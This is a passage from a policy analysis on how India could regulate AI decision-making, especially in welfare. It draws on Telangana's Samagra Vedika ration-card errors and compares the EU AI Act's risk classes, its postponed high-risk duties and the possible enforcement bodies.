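
| Duty | Model outside the EU Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | The Netherlands and Canada publish central lists of government systems | Article 49: public authorities register their use of high-risk systems |
| Impact assessment before use | Canada requires one from federal departments | Article 27: assess who is affected, the likely harms, human oversight and complaint procedures |
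| Notice | Ethiopia requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions | Article 26: tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them |
| Reasons | Colombia provides for source code or a meaningful explanation | Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Human review | Ethiopia lets people ask for human intervention | Article 26: give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
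| Appeal | The Kyrgyz Republic allows appeals to a regulator or court | No general appeal against the decision itself |

A register would have saved the journalists who investigated Telangana a lot of work. Besides the details Colombia requires, an Indian register could list how many decisions officials later reversed, which would provide the error rates missing for Samagra Vedika.

The data protection Act already requires impact assessments, but only from "significant" data fiduciaries that the central government names. The government could name a food department, but even then the Act would require only periodic assessments, and the first would not have to come before the system starts work. In Telangana, assessors might have asked early on what the software would do when a vehicle record lacked a date of birth. Departments have an incentive to approve their own projects, so an AI Act should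 also require them to publish the results of their assessments.

The rules on notice and reasons need more detail than the EU AI Act provides. Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", but an official could accurately describe the software's role without naming the record that led to a refusal.

Indian drafters should avoid a loophole in Ethiopia's right to contest a decision, which applies only when the decision is solely automated. In Telangana an official formally rejected each application, even if that official did little more than accept the software's result. A department could avoid a law modelled on Ethiopia's by having an official sign each decision. The notice duty in article 26 covers systems that "assist" in decisions as well as those that make them, and an Indian right to review should too. The reviewer would also need to see the underlying records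 and have the authority to overrule the match.

None of this works if the contract leaves the supplier in sole control of the code and test results. Adams and colleagues found that only 26% of countries have a framework for fair and accountable purchases of AI. Chile's purchasing directive covers bias mitigation and algorithmic auditing. Australia's framework calls for proof of performance testing and for suppliers to pass on knowledge, so that the government does not come to depend on one company. Terms like these would have made it harder for Telangana's civil supplies department to send questions about accuracy to somebody else.

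### Objections to binding the state

Police and security agencies have good reason to withhold operational details, such as which suspects a camera is set to identify. They will say that they cannot reveal which systems they use either, but they can disclose both to a judge or an inspector without making them public. Under article 49 of the EU AI Act, European police, migration and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the database that only certain officials can see. As Anandan explains, European police also have their own data protection directive, which limits what they can use personal data for and how long they can keep it, and requires logging, impact assessments and independent oversight.

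The EU AI Act is a less helpful model for intelligence agencies, because it excludes national security. For these agencies, India could borrow from article 23 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows restrictions on privacy rights only through a legislative measure that is necessary and proportionate. The measure must specify matters such as the data it covers and the safeguards against abuse. India's Supreme Court set a similar test in its 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, which held that privacy is a fundamental right. Secrecy about surveillance does not justify refusing to explain to someone why they lost their ration card.

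Officials who run welfare schemes worry instead that notices and reviews slow down the fight against fraud. In the earlier invented example of a state with 10 million households, the software flagged 475,000 ineligible households and 95,000 eligible ones. If every flagged household kept its rations for one month while officials checked, the state would feed five ineligible households for a month to protect each eligible one. The policy would break even if a wrongly excluded household would otherwise have gone five months without rations. If the check caught only half of the mistakes, the figure would be ten months, which is still far less than the more than seven years Bee went without rations.

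The trade-off is different for a large one-off payment, because the state may never recover the money. An Act could let a department withhold such a payment immediately, provided an official reviewed the case within a fixed number of days.

Whether the Act can bind state governments is a harder question, because India's Constitution divides subjects between Parliament and the state legislatures and gives policing and public order to the states. Samagra Vedika belongs to a state government, so an Act that bound only central ministries would not have helped Bee. There are precedents for covering the states. The data protection Act takes its definition of "State" from article 12 of the Constitution, which includes state governments and local authorities. The information law names "State Public Information Officers", as the old exemption quoted in Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data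 Protection Rules 2025* shows.

Although Parliament has passed these laws, a court could still find that an AI Act exceeded Parliament's powers. The risk seems low for welfare, because the Constitution lets both Parliament and the states legislate on social security and the supply of food. Parliament can also legislate on subjects that are on none of the constitutional lists, which may include automated decision-making as such. An Act that prescribed how state police investigate crime would be more open to challenge. Drafters could reduce that risk by writing general duties about notice, reasons and review, and by letting each state appoint the officers who handle complaints, as the information law does with its state commissions.

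Under section 17(2)(a) of the data protection Act, only the central government can exempt an agency from it. It could exempt one state's police force and refuse another's, perhaps because a rival party governed the second state. An AI Act should tie any exemption to a type of activity and apply it in every state.

Finally, governments rarely bind themselves, and GIRAI's 18% figure is good evidence of that. India's Parliament gave citizens a strong right to information in 2005, then weakened it in 2023 through a data protection Act. Nayak complains in the petition that the government did not present the change separately or have Parliament debate its effect on that right.

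Still, some governments have done it, often under pressure. The Dutch algorithm register came after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Colombia's directive came from the Attorney General's and Ombudsman's offices, which supervise public bodies and have less to lose from openness than the departments that run the systems. Politicians may also accept limits on power that they expect their opponents to hold next. Telangana's government, for example, has changed hands since the state built Samagra Vedika.

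Even if Parliament binds the state, ministers will have reasons to loosen the law later. The data protection Act makes that easy, because the central government can grant an exemption by notification. An AI Act could make it harder by requiring both Houses to approve each exemption by affirmative resolution, especially if exemptions lapsed after a year or two unless approved again. It could also bring the duties on departments and companies into force on the same day, which would give ministers a reason to have their own systems ready.

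## Classifying AI systems by risk: what India could take from the EU

Pattanaik wants India to borrow the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act. A law that put the same duties on every AI system would be too strict for a spelling checker or too lenient for software that can cancel a ration card, and the risk-based design is meant to avoid both mistakes. The Act became law in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the part that would matter most to a family in Telangana, days before it was due to apply.

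### How the EU Act sorts AI systems

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but nobody calculates a score for each system. Legislators decided in advance which uses were dangerous and put them on lists, so classifying a system mostly means finding out what it is for. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as it now stands, which a lawyer could apply in this order:

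1. Check the bans in Article 5. Nobody may sell or use a system for these purposes.
2. Check whether the system is high-risk. It is if it serves as a safety component in a product that needs an outside safety check, such as a lift, or if its use appears in Annex III. That list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.
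3. Check for an exemption. An Annex III system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people can never escape. A company that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system.
4. Check the transparency duties in Article 50. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones.
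5. Treat everything else, such as a spam filter, as minimal risk. The Act asks little of these systems beyond some support for staff training.

The EU bans ten uses of AI, including harmful manipulation, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predicting crime solely from someone's profile or personality. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. The two newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent.

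The EU Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Makers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The maker must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. It can also argue to the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk.

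### Duties and fines for high-risk systems

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. Telangana would probably be both, because it put a system built on EntityMatch into service under its own name, Samagra Vedika. Posidex would then be a supplier and would have to agree in writing what information and technical access it would give the state.

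| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks; check data for gaps and bias; test the system; state its accuracy in the instructions; make human control possible | Give oversight to trained people who have the authority to overrule the system |
| Approval | Check that the system meets the rules, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register it | Mainly for public bodies, which have extra duties |
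| During use | Monitor the system, correct or withdraw it if it is faulty, report serious incidents | Follow the instructions; use suitable input data; suspend the system if it endangers people; tell people that it is helping to decide about them |
| Records | Keep documents for ten years and logs for at least six months | Keep logs for at least six months |

Providers of most Annex III systems do the approval check themselves, without outside review. A department that built its own welfare software could therefore certify its own work.

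The duty to state accuracy would still have been useful in Telangana, where S Q Masood could not find out how accurate Samagra Vedika was. The provider owes this information to the deployer rather than to the public, but the department could no longer have said that it did not know.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border work. The Act has no such rule for matches between two database records, but India could write one. Even a single official comparing Syed Ali with Syed Hyder Ali might have caught the error.

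The maximum fines depend on the breach:

| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Banned use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most high-risk and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

For small and medium-sized companies, each of the first three limits is the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000 for breaking a high-risk duty, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million. The list of duties that carry the €15 million fine leaves out the impact assessment in Article 27, so member states have to set their own penalties for skipping it. They also decide whether and how much to fine public bodies.

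### Three systems classified

| | Welfare eligibility checker | Bank's credit scorer | Customer-service chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned use | Probably not | No | No |
| Annex III | Yes, point 5(a) | Yes, point 5(b) | No |
| Exemption | No, because it profiles people | No, because it profiles people | Not needed |
| Class | High-risk | High-risk | Transparency duties |
| Start of duties | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

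The welfare checker is the hardest of the three to classify. Article 5 bans social scoring, which includes judging people by their behaviour or characteristics and then treating them badly in a context unrelated to where the data came from. A lawyer for Bismillah Bee might argue that a vehicle register is unrelated to food. The argument would probably fail, because owning a car is reasonable evidence of income, and a check against eligibility rules is not much like a general score of someone's conduct.

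Point 5(a) of Annex III fits much better. It covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, legislators included these systems because people who apply for such benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

The department could not claim the exemption by arguing that its software only links records, because software that builds a picture of a household's wealth is profiling. Leaving the decision to an official would not be enough either. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Freshfields explains, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

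Under *Recital 58*, a credit scorer is high-risk because it determines access to financial resources or essential services. Point 5(b) covers only the scoring of individuals, so it excludes software that assesses a company's creditworthiness. It also excludes software for detecting financial fraud. A bank that uses a credit scorer has to carry out an impact assessment even though it is private. It can meet several other duties by following the financial rules that already govern its internal controls.

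The bank's chatbot merely has to tell customers that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious, and its provider has to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. If the bank then lets the chatbot decide who gets a loan, this change of purpose makes the chatbot high-risk, and the bank takes on the provider's duties.

The start dates in the table apply to new systems. A private high-risk system in use before December 2027 is exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes its design. Older systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. A similar clause in India would give Samagra Vedika, which dates from 2016, years of extra time to comply, and might exempt a bank's old scoring model permanently.

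### India's list of risks and South Korea's "high-impact" systems

India's AI Governance Guidelines also list risks: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. These categories describe how harm comes about and do not rank systems by severity. A film recommender that neglects Tamil cinema and a ration system that neglects Tamil speakers would both fall under bias, though the second could do much more harm. An official could use the list to identify risks, but not to decide which system to examine first or what to require of its owner.

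The committee also recommended a risk assessment framework for India based on evidence of actual harm. Such a framework would help decide which uses an Act should list, and the existing categories could serve as a checklist for testing each use.

South Korea is a closer comparison than the EU for a government that worries about holding back its technology industry. Its Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, which took effect on 22 January 2026, bans no uses. Its main category is "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, including health care, energy, transport, hiring, lending, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and public bodies' decisions on who qualifies for a service. The welfare checker and the credit scorer would probably be high-impact. The chatbot's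 operator would have to tell users in advance that they were dealing with AI.

Companies judge for themselves whether a system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm it. If it is, they must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the ministry promised to impose none for at least the first year.

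South Korea's law took effect on time, and a small company can probably afford to comply with it, but its fines are too small to matter to a large bank. Its duties apply to those who develop AI or offer services built on it, so they may not cover an organisation that buys a system and uses it internally. For India, the law's list of high-risk areas is more useful than its sanctions.

### Why Europe postponed the high-risk duties

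The Act states its technical requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy". European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into specifications, and a company that followed them would be presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still preparing the rest.

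Guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also late. It was due by 2 February 2026 but, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the Commission released only a draft, on 19 May, after taking time to include comments from interested parties. Meanwhile, national governments were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies and the bodies that would assess them.

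The Commission responded by proposing an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The Parliament voted for the final text on 16 June 2026 and, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports, the member states' governments approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to the late standards and national arrangements.

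| Rules | Start date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models | In force for new models; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbot notices and deepfake disclosure | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Two new bans; marking of output by older generative systems | 2 December 2026 | In force |
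| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |

The part on general-purpose models is therefore further along than the part on welfare and credit. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

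Smaller companies had also complained about cost. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimated a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The cost of a single system would be negligible for a large bank, but about 5 to 8 per cent of annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of €500,000. The Omnibus gives some relief by extending simplified documentation and lower fines to companies slightly above the usual size limit and by softening the duty to train staff, but it does not remove the main high-risk duties.

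Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act, thinks this was a missed opportunity. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time.

### Faults of design and faults of timing

India could avoid some of these problems by publishing standards and guidance first, appointing a regulator, and only then starting the countdown to compliance deadlines. This would not require a different kind of Act, and Europe's missed deadlines are not evidence that classifying systems by risk is a bad idea.

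Other problems would remain even if every standard had arrived on time, including Raposo's complaint about excessive demands and the difficulty of telling which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) take about six pages to cover public benefits alone. An Indian district office, unlike a large company, can't pay lawyers to read them.

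The postponement also exposed a design flaw. The EU set a single start date for all the high-risk duties, so the simple ones were delayed when the technical ones were not ready. A benefits office does not need a European standard to tell an applicant that software is helping to decide her claim, or to give an official the authority to overrule the software. Both duties are in Article 26, and the Omnibus moved both to December 2027.

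An Indian Act could give the two kinds of duty separate dates. Notice, reasons and human review could begin within a few months of the Act passing, while rules on testing and documentation could follow once standards exist. The Commission originally wanted the technical duties to start after it had confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which companies can plan around more easily. India could use the Commission's idea for the technical duties, but it would need the final date, because otherwise a ministry could postpone the duties forever by never finishing the standards.

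### What an Indian list should contain

Annex III would be a reasonable first draft for India. Its entries on benefits, credit, hiring, school admissions and worker management cover decisions that Indian institutions also make. But it reflects European assumptions about which failures are serious.

Annex III excludes biometric verification, where a system only confirms that people are who they claim to be. In Europe this usually means unlocking a phone or passing through an airport gate, where a failed check delays the traveller by a few minutes. In India, a failed face or fingerprint check at a ration shop can mean going home without grain. Point 5(a) might not cover this check either, because the shop is checking identity after the state has already decided that the household is eligible. An Indian list should therefore cover any automated step that can stop someone from receiving a benefit,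 from application to collection.

An Indian Act needs to mention caste explicitly. The EU bans the use of biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or political opinions, among other things, but its legislators had no reason to include caste. India could add caste to a similar ban, though that would not be enough, because software can infer caste from a surname or a neighbourhood without anyone recording it.

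Bias of this kind can affect any listed use, so it belongs under the duty to test systems rather than on the list. Suppose a ration system wrongly flags 1 per cent of eligible households overall but 4 per cent of those with surnames common in one community. The overall rate would hide this disparity, so developers would have to report error rates by caste, religion and language. They might need sensitive data to do this, and the Omnibus offers a model. It lets developers in Europe use such data to find and correct bias when no other data will do, but they must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards.

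A matching system that works well on names typed in English may do worse on names that clerks have transliterated from Telugu or Urdu. Article 10 requires data that suit a system's geographical and behavioural setting, and an Indian version should add language and script.

Policing would be the most contested entry. Annex III lists software that assesses the risk of reoffending, judges the reliability of evidence or profiles people during investigations. For facial recognition on recorded footage, the EU Act generally requires police to get authorisation within 48 hours, and it forbids untargeted use with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. A similar Indian rule would bear directly on A.A. Rahim's petition about the identification of protesters at Jantar Mantar. If security agencies persuaded Parliament to leave policing off the list, the Indian Act would not cover some of the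 systems that can harm people most.

The list also has to change over time. In the EU, the Commission can add a use within one of the eight areas if that use is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower overall protection. The Parliament and the member states can block either change, and adding an area requires new legislation.

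India should make removal harder than this, since its central government runs some of the systems that would be listed. MeitY could add a use by an ordinary rule, but should need an affirmative resolution to remove one. Parliament could also copy the criteria that the Commission must consider, which include how many people a system affects, whether they can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them and how easily someone can reverse the result. Ration software raises concerns on all four. If the criteria were in the Act, a court could ask the ministry why it had left a similar system off the list.

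### General-purpose models and agents

Classifying AI systems by a list of uses works best when each system has one purpose. The EU Act relies on the "intended purpose" that the provider states in its instructions and sales material. This is easy to identify for a credit-scoring system, but harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which can both draft letters and rank ration applications.

The EU makes anyone who puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use responsible as its provider, and requires the original provider to help with documents and technical access. This works for a food department that signs a contract and adapts a chatbot for welfare decisions. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the department with all the provider's duties but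 without the information it needs to carry them out. An Indian Act could close this gap by forbidding public bodies to use a system for a listed purpose unless the supplier has agreed to support that use.

Informal use is harder to deal with. A clerk who pastes fifty applications into a chatbot and asks which look suspicious has not bought, adapted or registered anything. AI agents add to the difficulty because they carry out tasks in several steps and choose many of those steps themselves. An official might tell an agent to clear a backlog of applications, and the agent might choose to consult the vehicle register. If that step caused harm, neither the supplier nor the official would have planned it.

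India should therefore attach the basic duties to the decision as well as to the software. If any automated tool contributed to refusing a benefit, the department would owe the applicant notice, reasons and a review, whatever the tool's maker had intended. The list would then need to name only the kinds of decision that matter, which change much more slowly than AI products. The list would work less well for testing and documentation, which would still depend on someone identifying the system.

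The EU's separate rules for powerful models cover dangers that a list of uses cannot, such as help with cyberattacks. Their weak point is the threshold of 10^25 operations, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. Under the Act, the Commission is expected to adjust the figure for this reason. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, ten times as high. India could set the number through delegated legislation and ask companies for the documents they already prepare for the EU, which would cost them little.

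### The case for sector rules

Some critics would drop the general list and let each regulator write rules for its own field. The Reserve Bank understands credit models and already inspects banks, and a medical regulator understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. A general AI law could duplicate or contradict their work, and companies would have to satisfy two authorities. MeitY's committee preferred existing regulators partly for reasons like these.

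Europe's experience gives this argument some support, since the EU evidently created overlaps that it then had to remove. The Omnibus moved machinery to the group of products that sector law mainly governs, and it lets the Commission lift AI Act duties where other product laws protect people equally well.

But sector rules work only where a sector has a regulator. A bank customer in India can turn to the Reserve Bank, but no comparable body inspects the software of a state food department or a police force. If India relied on sector rules alone, it would probably get its best AI rules in finance, where supervision is already strong, and its weakest in welfare and policing. Welfare and policing systems also cross sectors, and no single regulator covers all the records that Samagra Vedika combines.

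The EU's treatment of banks suggests a compromise. The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but lets banks meet several of its duties through financial rules that their supervisors already enforce. India's Act could set a short list of serious decisions and a few basic duties, and let the Reserve Bank and other capable regulators supply the detail. It could also leave out much of the EU's approval procedure, including declarations and CE marks. That procedure comes from European product safety law and accounts for a good part of the paperwork. A food department would gain little from putting a CE mark on its own software, and the mark would not help a widow whose card the department had cancelled.

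## Who would enforce the law, and with what tools

A right to reasons or a review does little to help a family unless somebody can make the department comply. India has several bodies that deal with AI, but none can order a state government to correct a system like Samagra Vedika. The Data Protection Board could come close to having that power after May 2027.

### The bodies India has

MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026. Vaishnaw chairs it, and Prasada is his deputy. The other eight members are the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, science and technology, and MeitY.

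The group's founding document, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), cites no Act and rests on the minister's approval. The group can coordinate policy, study gaps in the law and issue guidelines, but it cannot fine anyone or give orders to departments. Its tasks include ensuring that "firms are held accountable for compliance with local laws". It has no equivalent task for government departments, though it oversees national AI governance initiatives in both the public and private sectors.

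The group will also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Its criteria are whether the data, skills and legal framework exist and whether the labour market can adjust. These criteria measure readiness rather than harm, so welfare-matching software could easily end up under "deploy", since the states already have the databases and staff.

In an April column, Nadkarni noted criticism that the group has no seat for the Reserve Bank, the telecom regulator, the Data Protection Board or the other regulators whose work it is meant to coordinate. State governments have no seat either.

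MeitY created an expert committee on the same day to advise the group. Under MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), the IT Secretary chairs the committee, two members are professors and the other three represent industry associations. According to New Kerala, the government had promised in a white paper that the committee would have expertise in law, public policy, machine learning, AI safety and cybersecurity. The IT Secretary also convenes the group that the committee advises.

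The IndiaAI Safety Institute does the technical work: it conducts research, drafts standards and tests systems. The government announced it in January 2025 as a hub that universities, research institutes and companies could join to take on projects, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Scepticism about such an institute came largely from a fear that it would become another rule-making body, according to a 2024 Carnegie India commentary. The government avoided that by giving it no power to make rules. Without a statute behind it, the institute also has no legal right to demand access to a department's software.

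The Data Protection Board is different because an Act of Parliament created it. Under the data protection Act, it can investigate breaches, issue binding directions and impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees. The central government appoints its members, and its funding comes through MeitY. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a parliamentary report on the ministry's budget, records no spending by the Board up to 31 December 2025, but the Board had legally existed for only a few weeks by then. For 2026-27, MeitY requested 200 million rupees for the Board and received 100 million. The IndiaAI Mission, which funds the Safety Institute along with computing power and training, received 10 billion rupees.

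### Rules from the sector regulators

Regulators with their own statutes have gone further than the ministry in some fields. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which supervises the stock market, amended three sets of regulations in February 2025. According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), the firms SEBI regulates are now fully responsible for any AI they use, whether they built it or bought it, and are liable to investors for the results of relying on it. These binding regulations came a year before the rules on synthetic media that Pattanaik regards as India's first binding rules specific to AI.

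Pattanaik counts the Reserve Bank's Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI) among the government's existing measures. The framework's August 2025 report makes 26 recommendations on infrastructure, policy, capacity, governance, protection and assurance. AZB & Partners class these as guidance, but the Reserve Bank can turn any of them into an instruction that banks must follow, as it did with its order on cyber risk in June 2026. The competition regulator has so far only encouraged companies to audit their own AI systems.

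Draft guidelines issued by the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) on 30 October 2026 would require telecom companies to classify every AI system as high, medium or low risk. For example, software that manages network traffic could be high-risk because a wrong decision could cut off an area's mobile service (Kumar 2026, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*). A committee under a senior executive would review the systems at least once a year.

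EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) adds that a designated officer would have to approve each system before use, and that companies would report serious incidents to TRAI. One central database would record AI incidents, and another would record reports of harm to customers and how companies resolved them. Companies would also be responsible for AI they buy from vendors, a point that Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) puts first. Comments closed on 27 November, and TRAI has set no date for a decision.

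The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that in September TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, warned about systems that wrongly identify a legitimate customer as harmful. He wanted appropriate thresholds, logs of decisions, and a way to review mistakes and override them quickly. Bismillah Bee needed much the same safeguards from a food department, but Lahoti's authority covers only telecom companies.

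| Body | Legal basis | Main powers | Who appoints it | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance and Economic Group, with its expert committee | MeitY memoranda | Coordinate, advise, issue guidelines | The minister | No budget in the memoranda |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Government programme | Research, draft standards, test | MeitY, through the IndiaAI Mission | IndiaAI Mission |
| Data Protection Board | Data protection Act, 2023 | Investigate, direct, fine | Central government | MeitY's budget |
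| Reserve Bank | Reserve Bank of India Act, 1934, and banking law | Supervise, direct and fine banks | Central government appoints the governor | Its own income |
| SEBI | SEBI Act, 1992 | Regulate, inspect and fine market firms | Central government | Mainly fees |
| TRAI | TRAI Act, 1997 | Regulate and direct telecom companies | Central government | Central government grant |

The central government chooses the head of every body in the table, so none is fully independent. How independent each one is depends on how secure its officials' terms are, how easily a minister can cut its funding, and whether it can act without asking permission. The Reserve Bank is more independent by these measures than the Data Protection Board.

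From 13 May 2027, the Board could in principle order a state food department to correct a household's profile, because the Act's duties cover state bodies, subject to its exemptions. It could not order the department to restore a ration card, because its authority covers personal data but not the decisions officials make with that data. A fine would be an odd remedy, because it would transfer money from the state government, which has to buy the rice for rations, to the central government.

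### Three designs for a regulator

Independent oversight of AI is uncommon worldwide. In a foreword to Adams and colleagues' GIRAI, Dhar counts 28 countries out of 135 that have independent oversight bodies. By comparison, 106 countries are active on AI literacy. Dhar blames funders and campaigners as well as governments, because training courses are easier to fund than institutions that challenge the people in power.

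India could create a new independent authority, put a coordinating body over its existing regulators, or enforce the Act from a unit inside MeitY. The ministry's delayed consultation paper might have stated a preference.

| Design | Nearest Indian model | Main strength | Could it order a state to correct a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent authority | TRAI's 2023 proposal | Distance from the departments it checks | Yes, if the Act gives it that power |
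| Coordinating body | AI Governance and Economic Group | Uses regulators that know their fields | No, because welfare departments have no regulator |
| Unit inside MeitY | MeitY's work on the IT Rules | Quick and cheap to set up | Only through a direction from the central government |

TRAI (2023) proposed an independent authority three years before the op-ed. The telecommunications department had asked it in 2019 how the industry could use AI. TRAI concluded that it could not sensibly consider telecoms in isolation and recommended an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India to cover every sector. It also recommended legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. The authority and the binding obligations are also two of Pattanaik's main ideas. *TRAI’s AI recommendations under government review* reports that TRAI's chairman later said the government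 was considering them.

This authority would have had trouble helping anyone in Telangana. It could make regulations, but TRAI put enforcement among its "recommendatory functions", so it would advise others on how to enforce the rules. It would encourage state governments to adopt a national data policy but could not compel them. It would also oversee the ethical use of data while helping public bodies and companies make money from data, two jobs that can conflict. Parliament could adopt the proposed name and independence, but it would have to write the authority's powers itself.

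The right-to-information law provides a better model for those powers. State Information Commissions can order a state department to release a document, require it to compensate the applicant and fine the responsible officer personally. A committee that includes the leader of the opposition recommends the commissioners. An AI authority could have similar power to order a department to suspend a matching system, restore the benefits the system stopped and report back by a fixed date. But governments have often left seats on the information commissions vacant while appeals piled up, and an AI authority could fail in the same way.

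Coordination has advantages. TRAI presents its draft as a way of applying the national guidelines to telecoms, and it knows which software can bring down a network. A general authority would need years to learn this. A coordinating body could stop two regulators from contradicting each other and pass each complaint to the right one. But it would have nowhere to send Bee's complaint, because state food departments have no such regulator. The group would also need a statute to make its decisions binding.

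A unit inside MeitY could start work soonest, and the ministry has more technical staff than a new body could recruit in its first few years. It could also act on the states, because article 256 of the Constitution lets the central government give a state directions to ensure that it obeys an Act of Parliament. But a central minister would start a political quarrel by using this power against a state run by a rival party, and would be suspected of favouritism for not using it against a friendly one. MeitY also promotes the IT industry, and because it is responsible for Aadhaar, the unit would be checking its own ministry's systems.

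Parliament could leave banks to the Reserve Bank and telecom companies to TRAI, and create an independent authority only for public bodies and for serious decisions that no other regulator covers. State commissioners could hear complaints while the national authority set common standards. The Safety Institute could test systems for all of them if the Act gave it a right of access. This arrangement would cost less than a regulator for the whole economy, and it would fill the gap that the Telangana case exposed.

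### Public digital infrastructure and the techno-legal approach

Even a strong regulator could not read a million cancellation files. Pattanaik wants India to build on its public digital infrastructure. The most promising use of that infrastructure is to make departments create a record that a regulator can check.

The relevant parts of this infrastructure are identity checks, payments and consent-based data exchange between institutions. At a ration shop, a device sends a person's Aadhaar number and fingerprint to a central database, which returns a yes or no. To pay by UPI, a customer has to enter a PIN. In finance, licensed companies called Account Aggregators carry a customer's records, for example from a bank to a lender, but only after the customer agrees to a request that specifies the data and the purpose.

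In each system, the software works only if the rule is followed. On UPI, for example, a payment fails without the customer's PIN, whereas a law could forbid banks to pay out without the customer's authority and punish those that did. This is the core of the techno-legal approach, which Carnegie India's commentary calls a "third way" between American and European regulation. MeitY's February explainer on the guidelines recommends such measures to build transparency, fairness and security into AI systems.

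Opp's foreword to GIRAI supports the general idea. He wants "governance embedded into the systems through which AI actually reaches people", because officials adopt AI through many small purchases and software updates that no central policy covers.

Software can check that an official entered a reason, but not whether the reason is true. Automated checks work well for duties that involve a definite step, such as sending a letter, and poorly for duties that call for judgement, such as treating people fairly.

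### A ration cancellation, step by step

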